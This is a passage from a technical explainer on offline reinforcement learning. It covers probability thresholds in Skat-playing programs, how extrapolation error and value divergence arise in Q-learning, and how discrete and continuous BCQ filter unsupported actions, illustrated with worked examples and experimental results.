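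Once the threshold had removed the bad options, the values helped a little. The thresholded programs beat the imitation programs by 0.76, 0.60 and 0.93 points at the three bidding levels, in increasing order of A. They also played more of the bolder games the team had hoped for. At A = 0.89, grands made up 11.0% of all games with thresholded values and 9.2% with imitation.

The evidence for this smaller gain is much weaker than the evidence that the threshold prevents disaster. In the conference paper's t-tests at the 5% level, all three thresholded programs were significantly better than Kermit, and none of the imitation programs with adjusted bidding differed significantly from it. In the thesis, Rebstock used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed scores, at the stricter 1% level, and only the thresholded program with A = 0.85 remained significantly better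 than Kermit. Neither analysis compares the thresholded programs directly with the imitation programs. The advantage has the same sign at all three bidding levels, but those tournaments used the same deals, so they are not independent confirmations.

The thresholded program also kept its lead over imitation when a network played the cards instead of Kermit's search. The thresholded versions trailed the full Kermit by 1.30 points at A = 0.89 and 1.32 at 0.925, while the imitation versions trailed it by 2.05 and 1.94. At 0.85 the thresholded version reportedly beat Kermit by 1.05 points, but this figure looks doubtful because Kermit scored 22.39 in that tournament and between 24.14 and 24.55 in all the others in the series.

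Rebstock and colleagues report no results for other values of λ, but two of their programs are equivalent to extreme settings. With λ = 0, the threshold removes no actions, so the program is purely greedy. With λ above 0.5, at most one action can pass the threshold, so the program purely imitates if it plays the most likely action whenever none passes. For A = 0.89, the greedy program's result was −75.59 and the imitating program's was +0.37, compared with +0.97 for λ = 0.1. This system therefore needs some filtering, but a threshold of 0.02 or 0.3 might work better than 0.1, or much worse.

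### Later Skat programs

*Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) describes another use of imitation probabilities, which is to judge how likely each possible deal is. A player who bids high on hearts probably holds hearts, so the method weights each deal by multiplying the probabilities that people would have made each of the observed bids and plays with those cards. According to Rebstock's thesis, this improved Kermit's card play by 2.3 points per game in suit games and 1.6 in null games, with no significant gain in grand. The method has no cut-off, since an unlikely action only lowers a deal's weight.

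A later program that learned without human games also used a probability threshold. Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space*, trained a single network to predict both the next event in a game and the final score. The early training games came from random players and a weak scripted program, and the later ones from 20 rounds of play against earlier versions of the network. The program chose the highest-valued action among those with a probability of at least 0.05, in card play as well as in bidding and declaring. It scored 16.31 fewer points per game than Kermit. A look-ahead search that also considered only moves above 0.05 reduced the deficit to 9.84 points.

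These scores do not directly show how well the threshold works, because there was no version without it for comparison. The Skat program also had trouble learning to bid. When training began with only random players, it soon learned never to bid. In Hearts, another card game, a program using the same rule beat the leading program.

Edelkamp's Skat programs instead estimate winning chances by counting results in large collections of games. For null games, the 2019 program looks up the chance that the cards in each suit are safe and multiplies the four chances. If they are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the hand's estimated chance of winning is 9%. An ordinary hand can therefore get a suitably low estimate for Null Ouvert even if nobody ever declared it with that hand, provided that each suit's cards have occurred in some recorded null game. Kermit's null estimates work the same way. Multiplying the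 chances treats the suits as independent, which is a simplification, but Edelkamp found that the predictions differed from the results of 6 million expert games by at most 3%.

Suit games and grand need more complicated tables, with entries for combinations of features such as the number of trumps and aces. When a combination has too few games for a reliable estimate, the 2019 program uses a neighbouring entry, while the program in *On the Power of Refined Skat Selection* (Edelkamp, 2021) uses a smaller table with fewer features. The 2021 program also filters discards before scoring them. Rules written with the help of Skat experts, such as almost never discarding a trump, reduce the 66 possible pairs to between 5 and 20. Like a support mask, these rules exclude some actions before scoring, but they are based on expert judgement rather than on how often recorded players chose each action.

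Edelkamp (2025), in *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*, combined tables from more than 200 million human games with results from 30 million games that the program played against itself. Each table entry stores the number of games and the number of wins, and the program can ignore entries with too few games. The number of games directly measures how much evidence lies behind an estimate, while an imitation probability is only an indirect sign of it. This count is available because the designers decided in advance which hands to treat as similar, whereas a neural network groups hands implicitly.

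The new games improved the program slightly. In replays of 83,844 recorded deals, the share of results that matched the prediction of a solver able to see all the cards rose from 84.5% to 84.78%. But self-play could not replace the human games. After 22 million games of self-play alone, the share was 83.76%, and the table for suit games had 62,404 entries instead of 261,389. In 10 million of the self-play games, the program declared Null Ouvert, with or without the skat, about 4% of the time and won 90% of those games. It could therefore use the contract regularly without a behaviour-policy threshold.

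The most recent of these programs focuses on inferring who holds which cards. In *Inner-Learning*, Edelkamp (2026) automatically extracted 122 explicit rules from the code that an existing program used for this inference. Another 11 rules came from an expert's strategy document, and 6 more limit how many cards of a given group, such as jacks, a player can hold. With all 139 rules, the program's winning percentage rose from 84.65% to 85.84%. A planned extension would add a neural network trained on millions of games and use its most confident predictions to rule out completely some possible locations of hidden cards.

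## How the error spreads when values are learned from other values

The Skat value networks learned from the results of finished games. An inflated value for Null Ouvert could therefore lead to a bad choice of contract, but it never changed the label for a clubs game, which was that game's score. In Q-learning, however, the label for an action includes the highest estimated value in the next state. If that estimate is for an action missing from the data, its error becomes part of the label for the earlier action, even if the earlier action appears in the log thousands of times.

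### How one bad estimate travels backwards

Suppose a log contains many runs along the same path. In the last state on the path, the best recorded action is worth 20, but the network estimates 30 for an action that nobody took there. The maximum is then 10 too high. With γ = 0.99, the target for the action leading into that state is 9.9 too high, and the target one step earlier is 9.8 too high. About 9.0 of the error remains after ten steps back, and 3.7 after 100. A smaller discount factor shrinks the error faster. With γ = 0.9, 3.5 would remain after ten steps.

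The error stops at any state where a different action has a higher value than the inflated path. Elsewhere, more data cannot remove it, because every recorded visit has the same inflated target and extra visits only make the network fit that target more closely. A threshold that applies only to the final choice, like the one in Skat, would not help either. The action at the start of the path is common enough to pass the threshold, but its value is wrong because of an action ten steps later. A greedy agent will therefore tend to head for states in which the network overvalues an unfamiliar action.

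Each further update can also add an error of its own. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the accumulation with an inequality:

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Here ζₖ is the distance between the estimate after k rounds of training and the optimal value, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The fitting error δₖ is the distance between the new estimate and its target, which is calculated from the previous round's estimates. The inequality holds because an estimate's error can come only from missing its target and from the target's own error, which is the discounted error of the next state. If the fitting error is never more than 1, the total can reach 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

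Training reduces the fitting error only for recorded actions, but the maximum is taken over all actions. Kumar and colleagues plotted how the resulting errors spread on a small grid where the recorded policy usually walked to the wrong corner. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from rarely visited parts of the grid into well-covered ones. Estimating the recorded policy's own values spread much less error, but those values described a policy that misses the goal. Limiting the maximum to the likelier actions gave a better balance between containing errors and finding a good policy. The team also analysed this balance in a theorem about support.

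When values are stored in a table, the error is limited because the value of an unrecorded action never changes. Fujimoto and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper on learning without exploration that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of a slightly different environment. In that environment, taking an unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial value in the table. If that initial value is 30, the agent plans as though the action would earn a reward of 30. In a network, by contrast, the value of an unrecorded action can keep rising during training.

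### Feedback through shared weights

Even a network with a single weight, w, can produce runaway values. Suppose its estimate for a recorded action is w, and its estimate for the most promising action in the next state, an action nobody took, is 2w. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the recorded action is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. Training raises w towards this target, but any increase in w raises the target almost twice as much. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target, it multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from 1, w reaches 2.5 after ten updates and about 11,500 after 100.

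Regression on outcomes would give the same network a fixed target of 0, and each update would shrink w by a tenth. Q-learning would also be stable here if the log contained even one outcome for the other action, because that outcome's label of 0 would pull w down about four times as strongly as the bootstrapped target pushes it up.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this process self-excitation and extend the calculation to full networks. Let G(x,y) measure how strongly a training step on the input y changes the output for the input x. For one recorded pair x and the greedy pair x* in the next state, the gap between estimate and target grows if γG(x*,x) is larger than G(x,x). In the one-weight example, these quantities are 1.98 and 1. For a whole dataset, the gaps form a vector u, which changes at each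 step according to

uₜ₊₁ = (I + ηA)uₜ, where A = γG(X*,X) − G(X,X)

I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, X is the set of recorded state-action pairs, and X* contains the greedy pairs in the states that follow them. Once the greedy actions stop changing, values diverge if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning some pattern of errors reinforces itself. A higher γ makes this more likely, so the risk is greater in tasks with distant rewards.

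The theory made accurate predictions in Yue and colleagues' experiments. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, it implies that the inverse of the error falls linearly until it reaches zero, when the values become infinite. The team fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when training failed. With Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use, values grow more slowly. In a three-layer network they rose roughly with the cube of the number of training steps.

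The analysis leaves out policy constraints and the slowly updated copy of the network that many programs use for their targets, but it explains why unfamiliar actions are so often involved. In a plain network, a training step on one input can change the output for a distant input about 4.5 times as much as the output for the input it trained on. During divergence, the greedy actions moved to the edge of the permitted range, such as a motor at full power. Kang and colleagues instead found a drift towards a constant on image and text data, so the way a value network extrapolates seems to depend heavily on its design. When Yue and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size, the effect of a training step faded with distance and the values stayed stable.

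### Missing actions, biased samples and uneven training

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to a mismatch between the recorded data and the states and actions the learned policy would produce, and list three related causes.

The most direct cause is absent data, as with Null Ouvert on an ordinary hand.

Another source of error is model bias, which affects even recorded actions. If an action has random consequences, a log contains only a sample of them. If an action succeeds half the time but the log contains only one attempt, a success, the action appears always to succeed.

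The last cause, training mismatch, can remain even when the data cover everything. Training draws entries from the log uniformly, so an action that makes up 0.1% of the log contributes about 0.1% of the loss, even if the learned policy would take it half the time. Giving such entries more weight helps only if the log contains some.

For a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error. Let ε(s,a) be the true value of an action under a policy π minus the value learned from the log, so that overestimates are negative. Then

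ε(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)] × [r + γV̂(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) ε(s′,a′)

The outer sums run over possible next states s′, and the inner one over the actions a′ available there. The true probability of reaching s′ is p, and p̂ is its frequency in the log. V̂(s′) is the learned value of s′ when the agent follows π. The first part of the formula is the error made at this step because p̂ differs from p, with each difference weighted by V̂(s′). The second part is the average error in the next states, discounted by one step.

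For example, suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a learned value of 10 or one with a learned value of 0. The log contains only one attempt, which led to the better state. Ignoring discounting, the error at this step is (0.5 − 1) × 10 + (0.5 − 0) × 0 = −5. If the learned values of both next states are also 4 too high, they add −4, so the action's value is 9 too high. Zhang and colleagues derived a similar formula in 2026, but compared the learned values with those of the optimal policy, which adds a term for the difference between the two policies.

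In an environment without randomness, one example is enough to establish what an action does. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in such an environment, the tabular error is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the policy uses only recorded transitions. This result motivated their algorithm BCQ. When outcomes are random, eliminating the error may require infinitely many examples.

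Their paper also contains a small example in which data from an optimal policy lead to a bad policy. The environment has two states. In the first, the action "go" earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. In the second, "back" earns nothing and returns the agent to the first. The log contains one example of each action. An older method estimates an action's value by averaging over its recorded examples in similar states. With only one example of each action, it must use the same value in both states. If γ = 0.99, it gives "go" 50.25 and "back" 49.75, and both values are correct for the states where the log contains those actions. But the greedy policy chooses "go" in both states because its value is higher, so the agent reaches the second state and never returns for another reward.

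That method used only recorded actions in its targets. If the targets took the maximum over extrapolated values as well, the value v of "go" would satisfy v = 1 + 0.99v, which gives v = 100. The value of a recorded action would then be almost twice what it should be, even though the log contains no bad decisions or noise.

### The Hopper and HalfCheetah experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much extrapolation error matters in practice on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's actions are continuous motor commands, so a program cannot list them all and choose the best. The team used DDPG, an actor–critic algorithm in which a value network (the critic) estimates the value of actions and a policy network (the actor) learns to output actions with high estimates. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent trained without itself controlling the robot.

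| Experiment | Source of the data | Result for the agent that could not act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final buffer | Everything another DDPG agent did in 1 million training steps, with large random variations in its actions | Worse than the agent that collected the data, with highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The growing record of another DDPG agent, with both agents training on it at the same time | Worse in every trial, with diverging values |
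| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging values |

The concurrent experiment gave the most striking result. The agent that controlled the robot learned well, and its value estimates were stable. A second agent, trained with the same algorithm on the same data, did much worse. The two began with different policies, and only the first could correct its mistakes by acting. Ostrovski and colleagues later based their Atari experiments on the same design.

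In the imitation experiment, the agent could have succeeded by copying the expert, but it quickly moved to actions the expert never took, because the critic assigned them higher values. The final-buffer result suggests that varied data alone does not prevent this problem. The heavy random variation in that dataset should have covered many more actions, but the value estimates were still unstable.

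Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a different actor–critic algorithm called SAC. They trained it on expert data and compared the returns it achieved with the values it had learned. The returns were negative, while the values were positive and so large that the team plotted their logarithms. Larger sets of expert data did not help, just as more Null Ouvert games with suitable hands would not have helped the Skat network. This suggests that the cause was not overfitting, in which a network memorises a small sample, because more data normally fixes that.

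These experiments, from 2019, used algorithms designed for agents that keep collecting data. They show what bootstrapping can do without safeguards and prompted much of the later work on offline learning. They are a poor guide to how often current offline algorithms fail, since most now constrain the policy, the values or both.

### When values still diverge

Those protections can fail when data is scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine standard datasets of simulated robots. The values diverged in every algorithm they tested, including those that keep the policy close to the data or deliberately lower uncertain values. Random sampling makes the problem worse because it breaks up the recorded runs, so the sample usually lacks the transition that starts from the next state. In a complete run, that transition is usually present, and training on it keeps the next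 state's value under control.

In this setting, layer normalisation raised the total score over the nine tasks from about 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, an actor–critic algorithm with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. For CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, the total rose from about 50 to 300. Normalisation made little difference with the full datasets.

More recent work has found that the optimiser also affects whether errors grow. In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) analysed the critic's training under Adam, which combines each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. They derived a matrix that describes how errors change from one update to the next. Near the end of training, when the greedy actions and the network's sensitivities hardly change, errors die out if and only if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is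 below 1. In supervised regression the matrix has no bootstrapping term, which explains why training collapses much less often there.

TD3+BC converged when trained on data from a simulated walking robot but collapsed on recordings of people turning a pen with a simulated hand. Qiao and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with a version that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix closer to perpendicular, which limits how far errors can reinforce one another. On the pen task, the score rose from −4.1 to 83.1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Across nine locomotion tasks with small datasets of 10,000 samples, the average rose from 29.6 to 66.1. The data and the policy constraint were the same with both optimisers, so missing actions cannot fully explain the original failure.

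The gains were much smaller for algorithms whose values were already more stable. For IQL, which learns values without evaluating unrecorded actions, the locomotion average rose from 47.3 to 53.6. On the hand tasks, one of the stronger algorithms scored slightly worse with the new optimiser. Divergence therefore remains a serious risk for some combinations of algorithm and data, though many others now avoid it.

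Stable values do not guarantee a good policy. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested layer normalisation in online learning, on a simulated walking robot whose network trained heavily on each new sample. It reports that an alarm for runaway values went off in 17 of 32 ordinary runs and in none of the 32 normalised runs. But in the pairs where neither run triggered the alarm, the normalised version achieved only about a third of the ordinary version's return. In offline learning, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that normalisation stabilised values with little harm to the policy.

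### Whether values or policies are the bottleneck

An offline algorithm must also turn its values into a policy, a step called policy extraction. With seven Skat contracts, the program can just compare their values, but the choice of method matters more when actions are continuous. Park, Frans and colleagues challenged the common assumption that poorly learned values explain most of offline RL's poor results in their 2024 paper *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They separately varied the amount of data for the value network and for the policy, in more than 15,000 training runs across eight environments.

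The method for extracting a policy from learned values often mattered more than the method for learning the values. A comparison on one walking task included two methods of each kind. One extraction method, weighted imitation, copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. The other adjusts the policy directly towards higher-valued actions, with a penalty for departing from the recorded data.

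| Value learning | Weighted imitation | Direct adjustment with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 99 | 191 |
| Values of the behaviour policy | 94 | 193 |

Changing the extraction method roughly doubled the score, but changing the value method barely affected it. Direct adjustment did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method.

Park and colleagues also let trained agents practise in six environments. In many of them, practice brought the agents' actions closer to an expert's in the states the agents themselves reached, but hardly changed their accuracy in states like those in the log. Much of the remaining weakness therefore came from poor choices in unfamiliar states rather than familiar ones.

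An important limit of this evidence is that the study used only methods that learn values without involving the learned policy. This excluded the loop in which an actor shifts toward actions the critic overestimates and those errors then enter the targets. The results therefore apply to algorithms that already avoid much of the problem Fujimoto and Kumar described. There was also a clear exception in a large maze with a distant reward and poor recorded runs, where the behaviour policy's values scored zero with every extraction method, while IQL's values scored between 12 and 24.

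Work from 2026 adds support to both sides. Qiao and colleagues call learning the critic the main bottleneck, and their results on the pen task fit that view. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) does not change the values and focuses on how the actor uses them. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lin, Shan and colleagues measured how often trained actors chose actions outside a region containing about 95% of an imitation policy's actions. After training from the same starting point, pure imitation produced 6.8% of its actions outside this region, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two methods in which the critic guided the actor. The actions outside the region also tended to have higher estimated values.

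Lin and colleagues then trained the actor by imitation alone, let it propose several actions, and used the critic only to choose among them. With values learned by IQL in both cases, average success over 30 tasks rose from 47.89% to 68.49%. Even a critic trained by plain Q-learning worked well, and did better than IQL's in most environments. Bootstrapping can also inflate the values of common actions, but the choice depends only on which proposed action has the highest value, so errors that raise all the values by a similar amount do no harm.

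Value errors become harder to avoid when a task needs many steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to 1 billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, for four difficult simulated robot tasks. They also removed goals that required generalising beyond the data. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, moving eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters did not solve it either. One of the four methods was pure imitation, which has no value errors, so long tasks must also be difficult for the policy itself.

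A simpler experiment isolated the value errors using a combination lock, a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the necessary steps, so there were no missing actions to overvalue. The team compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. In a lock with 512 states, information about the goal must pass through 512 successive estimates in ordinary Q-learning but only eight in the other version. As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated faster, and its value estimates accumulated large errors. Small fitting errors can therefore build up even when the data are complete.

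The inequality from Kumar and colleagues shows why fewer estimates help. If each target adds an error of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the total error can reach 100 with one-step targets but only 1/(1 − 0.99⁶⁴), or about 2.1, with 64-step targets. The two studies by Park's group are therefore compatible. Extraction can be the main limit in tasks of moderate length with reasonably stable values, while accumulated value errors matter more as tasks grow longer.

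A drawback of longer targets is that their recorded rewards come from the behaviour policy's actions. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study targets that average over many lengths, with a setting λ that gives more weight to the longer ones. This λ is unrelated to the probability threshold in Skat. The resulting values are those of a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. This reduces overestimation but moves the values towards those of the behaviour policy, that is, the people or programs that made the log.

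Other ways of shortening the problem can discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training only on segments of fixed length can make an optimal policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in simple environments with unlimited data. If two actions earn the same rewards for the next 50 steps and differ only after that, an objective that covers 50 steps gives both the same value.

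## Thresholds inside Q-learning: discrete BCQ

The Skat program applied its threshold only to its final choice of action. In Q-learning, that would not keep inflated values out of the training targets. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) therefore takes the maximum only over actions that the data support, both when computing the target and when choosing the final action. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ in their 2019 paper on learning without exploration. Their benchmark paper from the same year contains a simpler version for actions that a program can list, such as Skat declarations or joystick moves.

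### What the constraint guarantees

In the simplest version, a table holds the values, and the target for an entry with reward r and next state s′ is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ that the log contains for s′

Suppose a log contains two runs through the same middle state. The first earns 5 before that state and 1 after it, and the second earns 2 before it and 8 after it. Without discounting, the runs return 6 and 10. Taking the constrained maximum selects the better recorded action at each point, so the learned policy returns 5 + 8 = 13 without relying on any unrecorded action.

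Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- The log is coherent. This means that for every next state in the log, the log also contains an action taken from that state, unless the episode ended there.
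- Training keeps returning to every entry, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. A rate of 1/k for the kth update qualifies.

A log of complete runs is always coherent, but the random 1% samples in which Yue and colleagues saw values diverge generally were not. Unlike the proof for ordinary Q-learning, this proof does not require data on every action in every state. If the data do include them all, the constraint rules out no actions, and the method reaches the optimal values under the usual conditions, even when outcomes are random.

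Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the learned policy at least matches the behaviour policy from any state in the log, but their proof compares it only with policies whose every action appears in the log. If a player finds a brilliant move once in 1,000 visits to a state and the log misses it, the player's true average may be higher than the best average achievable with the logged actions.

The guarantee also fails when the log is limited and outcomes are random, because the constraint allows a recorded action even if its few recorded results were lucky.

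The table version is of little use for large problems, because exact states seldom recur. There are about 64.5 million possible ten-card Skat hands, so many hands in a log of 23 million decisions would appear only once. The rule would permit only the recorded action for those hands, so the program could only imitate the log. A practical version has to judge which actions are common in similar states, and discrete BCQ does this with an imitation network.

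### The discrete algorithm

Discrete BCQ trains a value network Q and an imitation network, whose probabilities are p(a|s). It also keeps an older copy of the value network, Q⁻, for calculating targets. In any state s, it permits the actions for which

p(a|s) / max p(b|s) > τ

where the maximum runs over all actions b, so this is a relative threshold. After setting the starting weights of the networks, the program repeats the following steps:

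1. Draw a small batch of entries (s, a, r, s′) at random from the log.
2. For each entry, calculate the imitation probabilities in s′, divide them by the largest one, and discard every action whose ratio is not above τ.
3. Among the remaining actions, find a*, the one with the highest current value Q(s′,a*).
4. Calculate the target r + γQ⁻(s′,a*), which takes the value of a* from the older copy.
5. Adjust the value network to bring Q(s,a) closer to the target.
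6. Adjust the imitation network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p(a|s), for the recorded action.
7. At regular intervals, replace the older copy with the current value network.

Suppose the next state is the delivery robot's junction from the first section. The imitation probabilities for left, straight on and right are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the current estimates are 5.1, 3.9 and 6.3. Dividing each probability by the largest, 0.60, gives ratios of 1, 0.65 and 0.017. With τ = 0.3, the filter removes the right turn, so a* is the left turn. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the older copy's estimate for the left turn is 4.8, then the target is 0.99 × 4.8 ≈ 4.75. Without the filter, a* would be the right turn, and its inflated value would enter the target.

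Steps 3 and 4 are the Double DQN method. The filter excludes actions with little data, and the double estimate reduces the overestimation that noise causes among the actions that remain.

For step 5, Fujimoto and colleagues used the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and the size of the error minus 0.5 for larger ones. An error of 10 therefore has a loss of 9.5 instead of 50, so a few bad targets have less influence on the network.

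The two networks learn at the same time. At the start of training, the imitation probabilities are usually close to equal, so nearly every action passes the filter. The early targets can therefore contain the errors that the filter is meant to exclude, and later updates have to correct them. Training the imitation network first would avoid this.

Once training is over, the agent chooses the highest-valued action among those that pass the same test in its current state.

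The threshold τ sets how far the agent can depart from the recorded decisions. With τ = 0, every action passes because the network gives each one a probability above zero, and the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning in its Double DQN form. With τ just below 1, only the most likely action and any near ties pass, so the agent imitates the recorded decisions and its learned values hardly matter. The paper also describes τ = 1 as imitation, but the formula as written would then permit no action, because the most likely action's ratio is exactly 1 and the test requires a ratio above τ. A program can avoid this by using a value such as 0.9999 or changing the test to "at least τ".

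### Filtering the target as well as the choice

Suppose an agent has two common actions, A and B, with no immediate rewards and γ = 0.99. Action A leads to a state where the best recorded action is worth 20, but where the network gives an unrecorded action a value of 40 when its true value is 5. Action B leads to a state where the best action is worth 25 and no value is inflated.

| Where the program filters | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | What the agent does | True return |
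| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 39.6 | 24.75 | A, then the unrecorded action | 4.95 |
| Final choice only | 39.6 | 24.75 | A, then the best recorded action | 19.8 |
| Target and final choice | 19.8 | 24.75 | B, then the best action | 24.75 |

Filtering the final choice prevents most of the loss here. But the agent still goes to the wrong state, because that state's estimated value is based on an action that the filter will block there. Such errors could add up over many steps, and only a filter in the target corrects them.

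Filtering only the target is not enough either. The older method in the previous section's two-state example used only recorded actions in its targets but failed because its final greedy choice compared all actions. With an accurate imitation network, BCQ would permit only "go" in the first state and only "back" in the second, which is the optimal policy.

The benefit of filtering actions in the target depends on whether value errors change the order of the permitted actions. If all values are too high by a similar amount, filtering only the final choice can be enough, which may be why Lin and colleagues' method worked well with plain Q-learning. It is probably not enough if values diverge or are inflated much more on some paths than on others.

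### Relative and absolute thresholds

BCQ's relative threshold and the Skat program's absolute one can give very different results for the same probabilities.

| Imitation probabilities | Actions kept with λ = 0.1 | Actions kept with τ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Twenty actions with 0.05 each | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the ratios are 1, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.15, so τ = 0.3 keeps two actions. The relative rule is equivalent to an absolute threshold of τ times the highest probability in each state, which is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 here. With τ = 0.3, the rule is stricter than λ = 0.1 when the most likely action has a probability above one third, and more lenient when that probability is lower.

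The relative rule's main practical advantage is that it always keeps at least one action if τ is below 1, so the program needs no fallback. It also works without adjustment whether a game has 4 actions or 400, whereas an absolute threshold of λ = 0.1 can never keep more than ten.

However, the relative rule is strict where people mostly agree. In the ordinary Skat hand discussed earlier, the imitation probabilities were 0.80 for clubs and 0.15 for spades. The absolute rule kept both options for the value network to choose between, but τ = 0.3 would leave only clubs. It would also leave only Null Ouvert on the hand that suited that contract, where the probabilities were 0.70 for Null Ouvert and 0.20 for plain null. With τ = 0.3, the Skat program would therefore often have imitated people where it actually used its values.

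The imitation network can assign equal probabilities to all twenty actions because the recorded players varied their choices, in which case the data may cover all twenty well. It can also do so because the state is unfamiliar and it cannot predict what players would do. The rule keeps all twenty actions in both cases, although the filter is most needed in the second.

### The nine-game Atari test

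Fujimoto and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games. For each game, they trained an agent online with DQN, the original form of deep Q-learning, for 10 million steps, which left it only partly trained. They froze this agent and used it to record 10 million new transitions. It chose actions at random 20% of the time in 80% of episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest, so the log contained both exploration and the agent's best play. The offline algorithms trained only on this log, with three runs each, and BCQ used τ = 0.3 throughout.

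BCQ outperformed every other offline algorithm in all nine games, and its value estimates remained stable. Three standard algorithms with no protection against unfamiliar actions performed poorly. The best of them was QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. It generally scored below the noisy policy that had generated the data. KL-Control, which penalises departures from an imitation policy instead of forbidding them, often started well and then collapsed as its values diverged downwards. It did well in Enduro and Seaquest, where its values stayed stable.

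In most games, though, BCQ only matched the frozen agent playing without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore described the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true learning from a fixed batch, at least when the data contain little exploration.

How the data was generated helps explain this. Averaged over episodes, the frozen agent chose at random about 16% of the time. In a game with six actions, it took its preferred action with a probability of about 0.87 and each other action with a probability of about 0.027. The ratio of the second probability to the first is about 0.03, a tenth of the threshold. A perfect imitation network would therefore have left only the preferred action in every state, and BCQ would have reproduced the frozen agent without its random choices. The value network could affect the choice only where the imitation network's predictions left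 the agent's preferred action unclear.

The test is therefore strong evidence that the filter prevents collapse, but weak evidence that the values improve on the recorded decisions. It did not include an agent that took the most likely action under the imitation network, which might have scored about as well. The test also does not show whether filtering the target was necessary, because BCQ filtered both the target and the final choice, and the standard algorithms filtered neither.

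The need for a filter also depends on how the log was collected. Agarwal and colleagues trained offline on everything an online agent had experienced during 50 million steps of learning, as its policy kept changing, and standard algorithms did about as well on this data as an online agent. Fujimoto and colleagues contrast these results with their own from the nine-game log, which a single policy generated. They consider this setup closer to real systems, where one policy usually stays in use for some time.

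### Sampling candidates instead of setting a cut-off

Fujimoto and colleagues designed the original BCQ for robots with continuous motor commands, so it samples actions instead of comparing their probabilities. A generative model learns to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. BCQ draws N = 10 actions from this model, uses another network to adjust each one slightly to raise its estimated value, and selects the action with the highest estimate.

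The same procedure supplies the candidate actions for the training target. To discourage actions that lead to uncertain states, BCQ trains two value networks and weights the lower estimate by 0.75 and the higher by 0.25. If the networks value an action at 20 and 30, the target uses 22.5.

This procedure has no explicit threshold, but the number of samples has a similar effect. If a type of action has probability p under the generative model, the chance that at least one of N samples is of that type is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

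| Probability of the action | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

N therefore acts as a soft threshold. With 10 samples, an action with probability 0.067 enters the comparison about half the time. With 100 samples, an action needs a probability of only 0.007 to enter as often. Drawing more candidates gives overestimated rare actions more chances to be selected.

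A soft threshold reduces the damage from such actions without eliminating it. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.01 and its estimated value is 10 higher than any other candidate's. With 10 sampled candidates, it raises the average training target by about 1, before discounting, instead of 10. But if every state has such an action, the agent will still take one about 96 times in an episode of 1,000 decisions. A hard threshold of 0.1 would prevent this, but it would also exclude any rare action that really was better.

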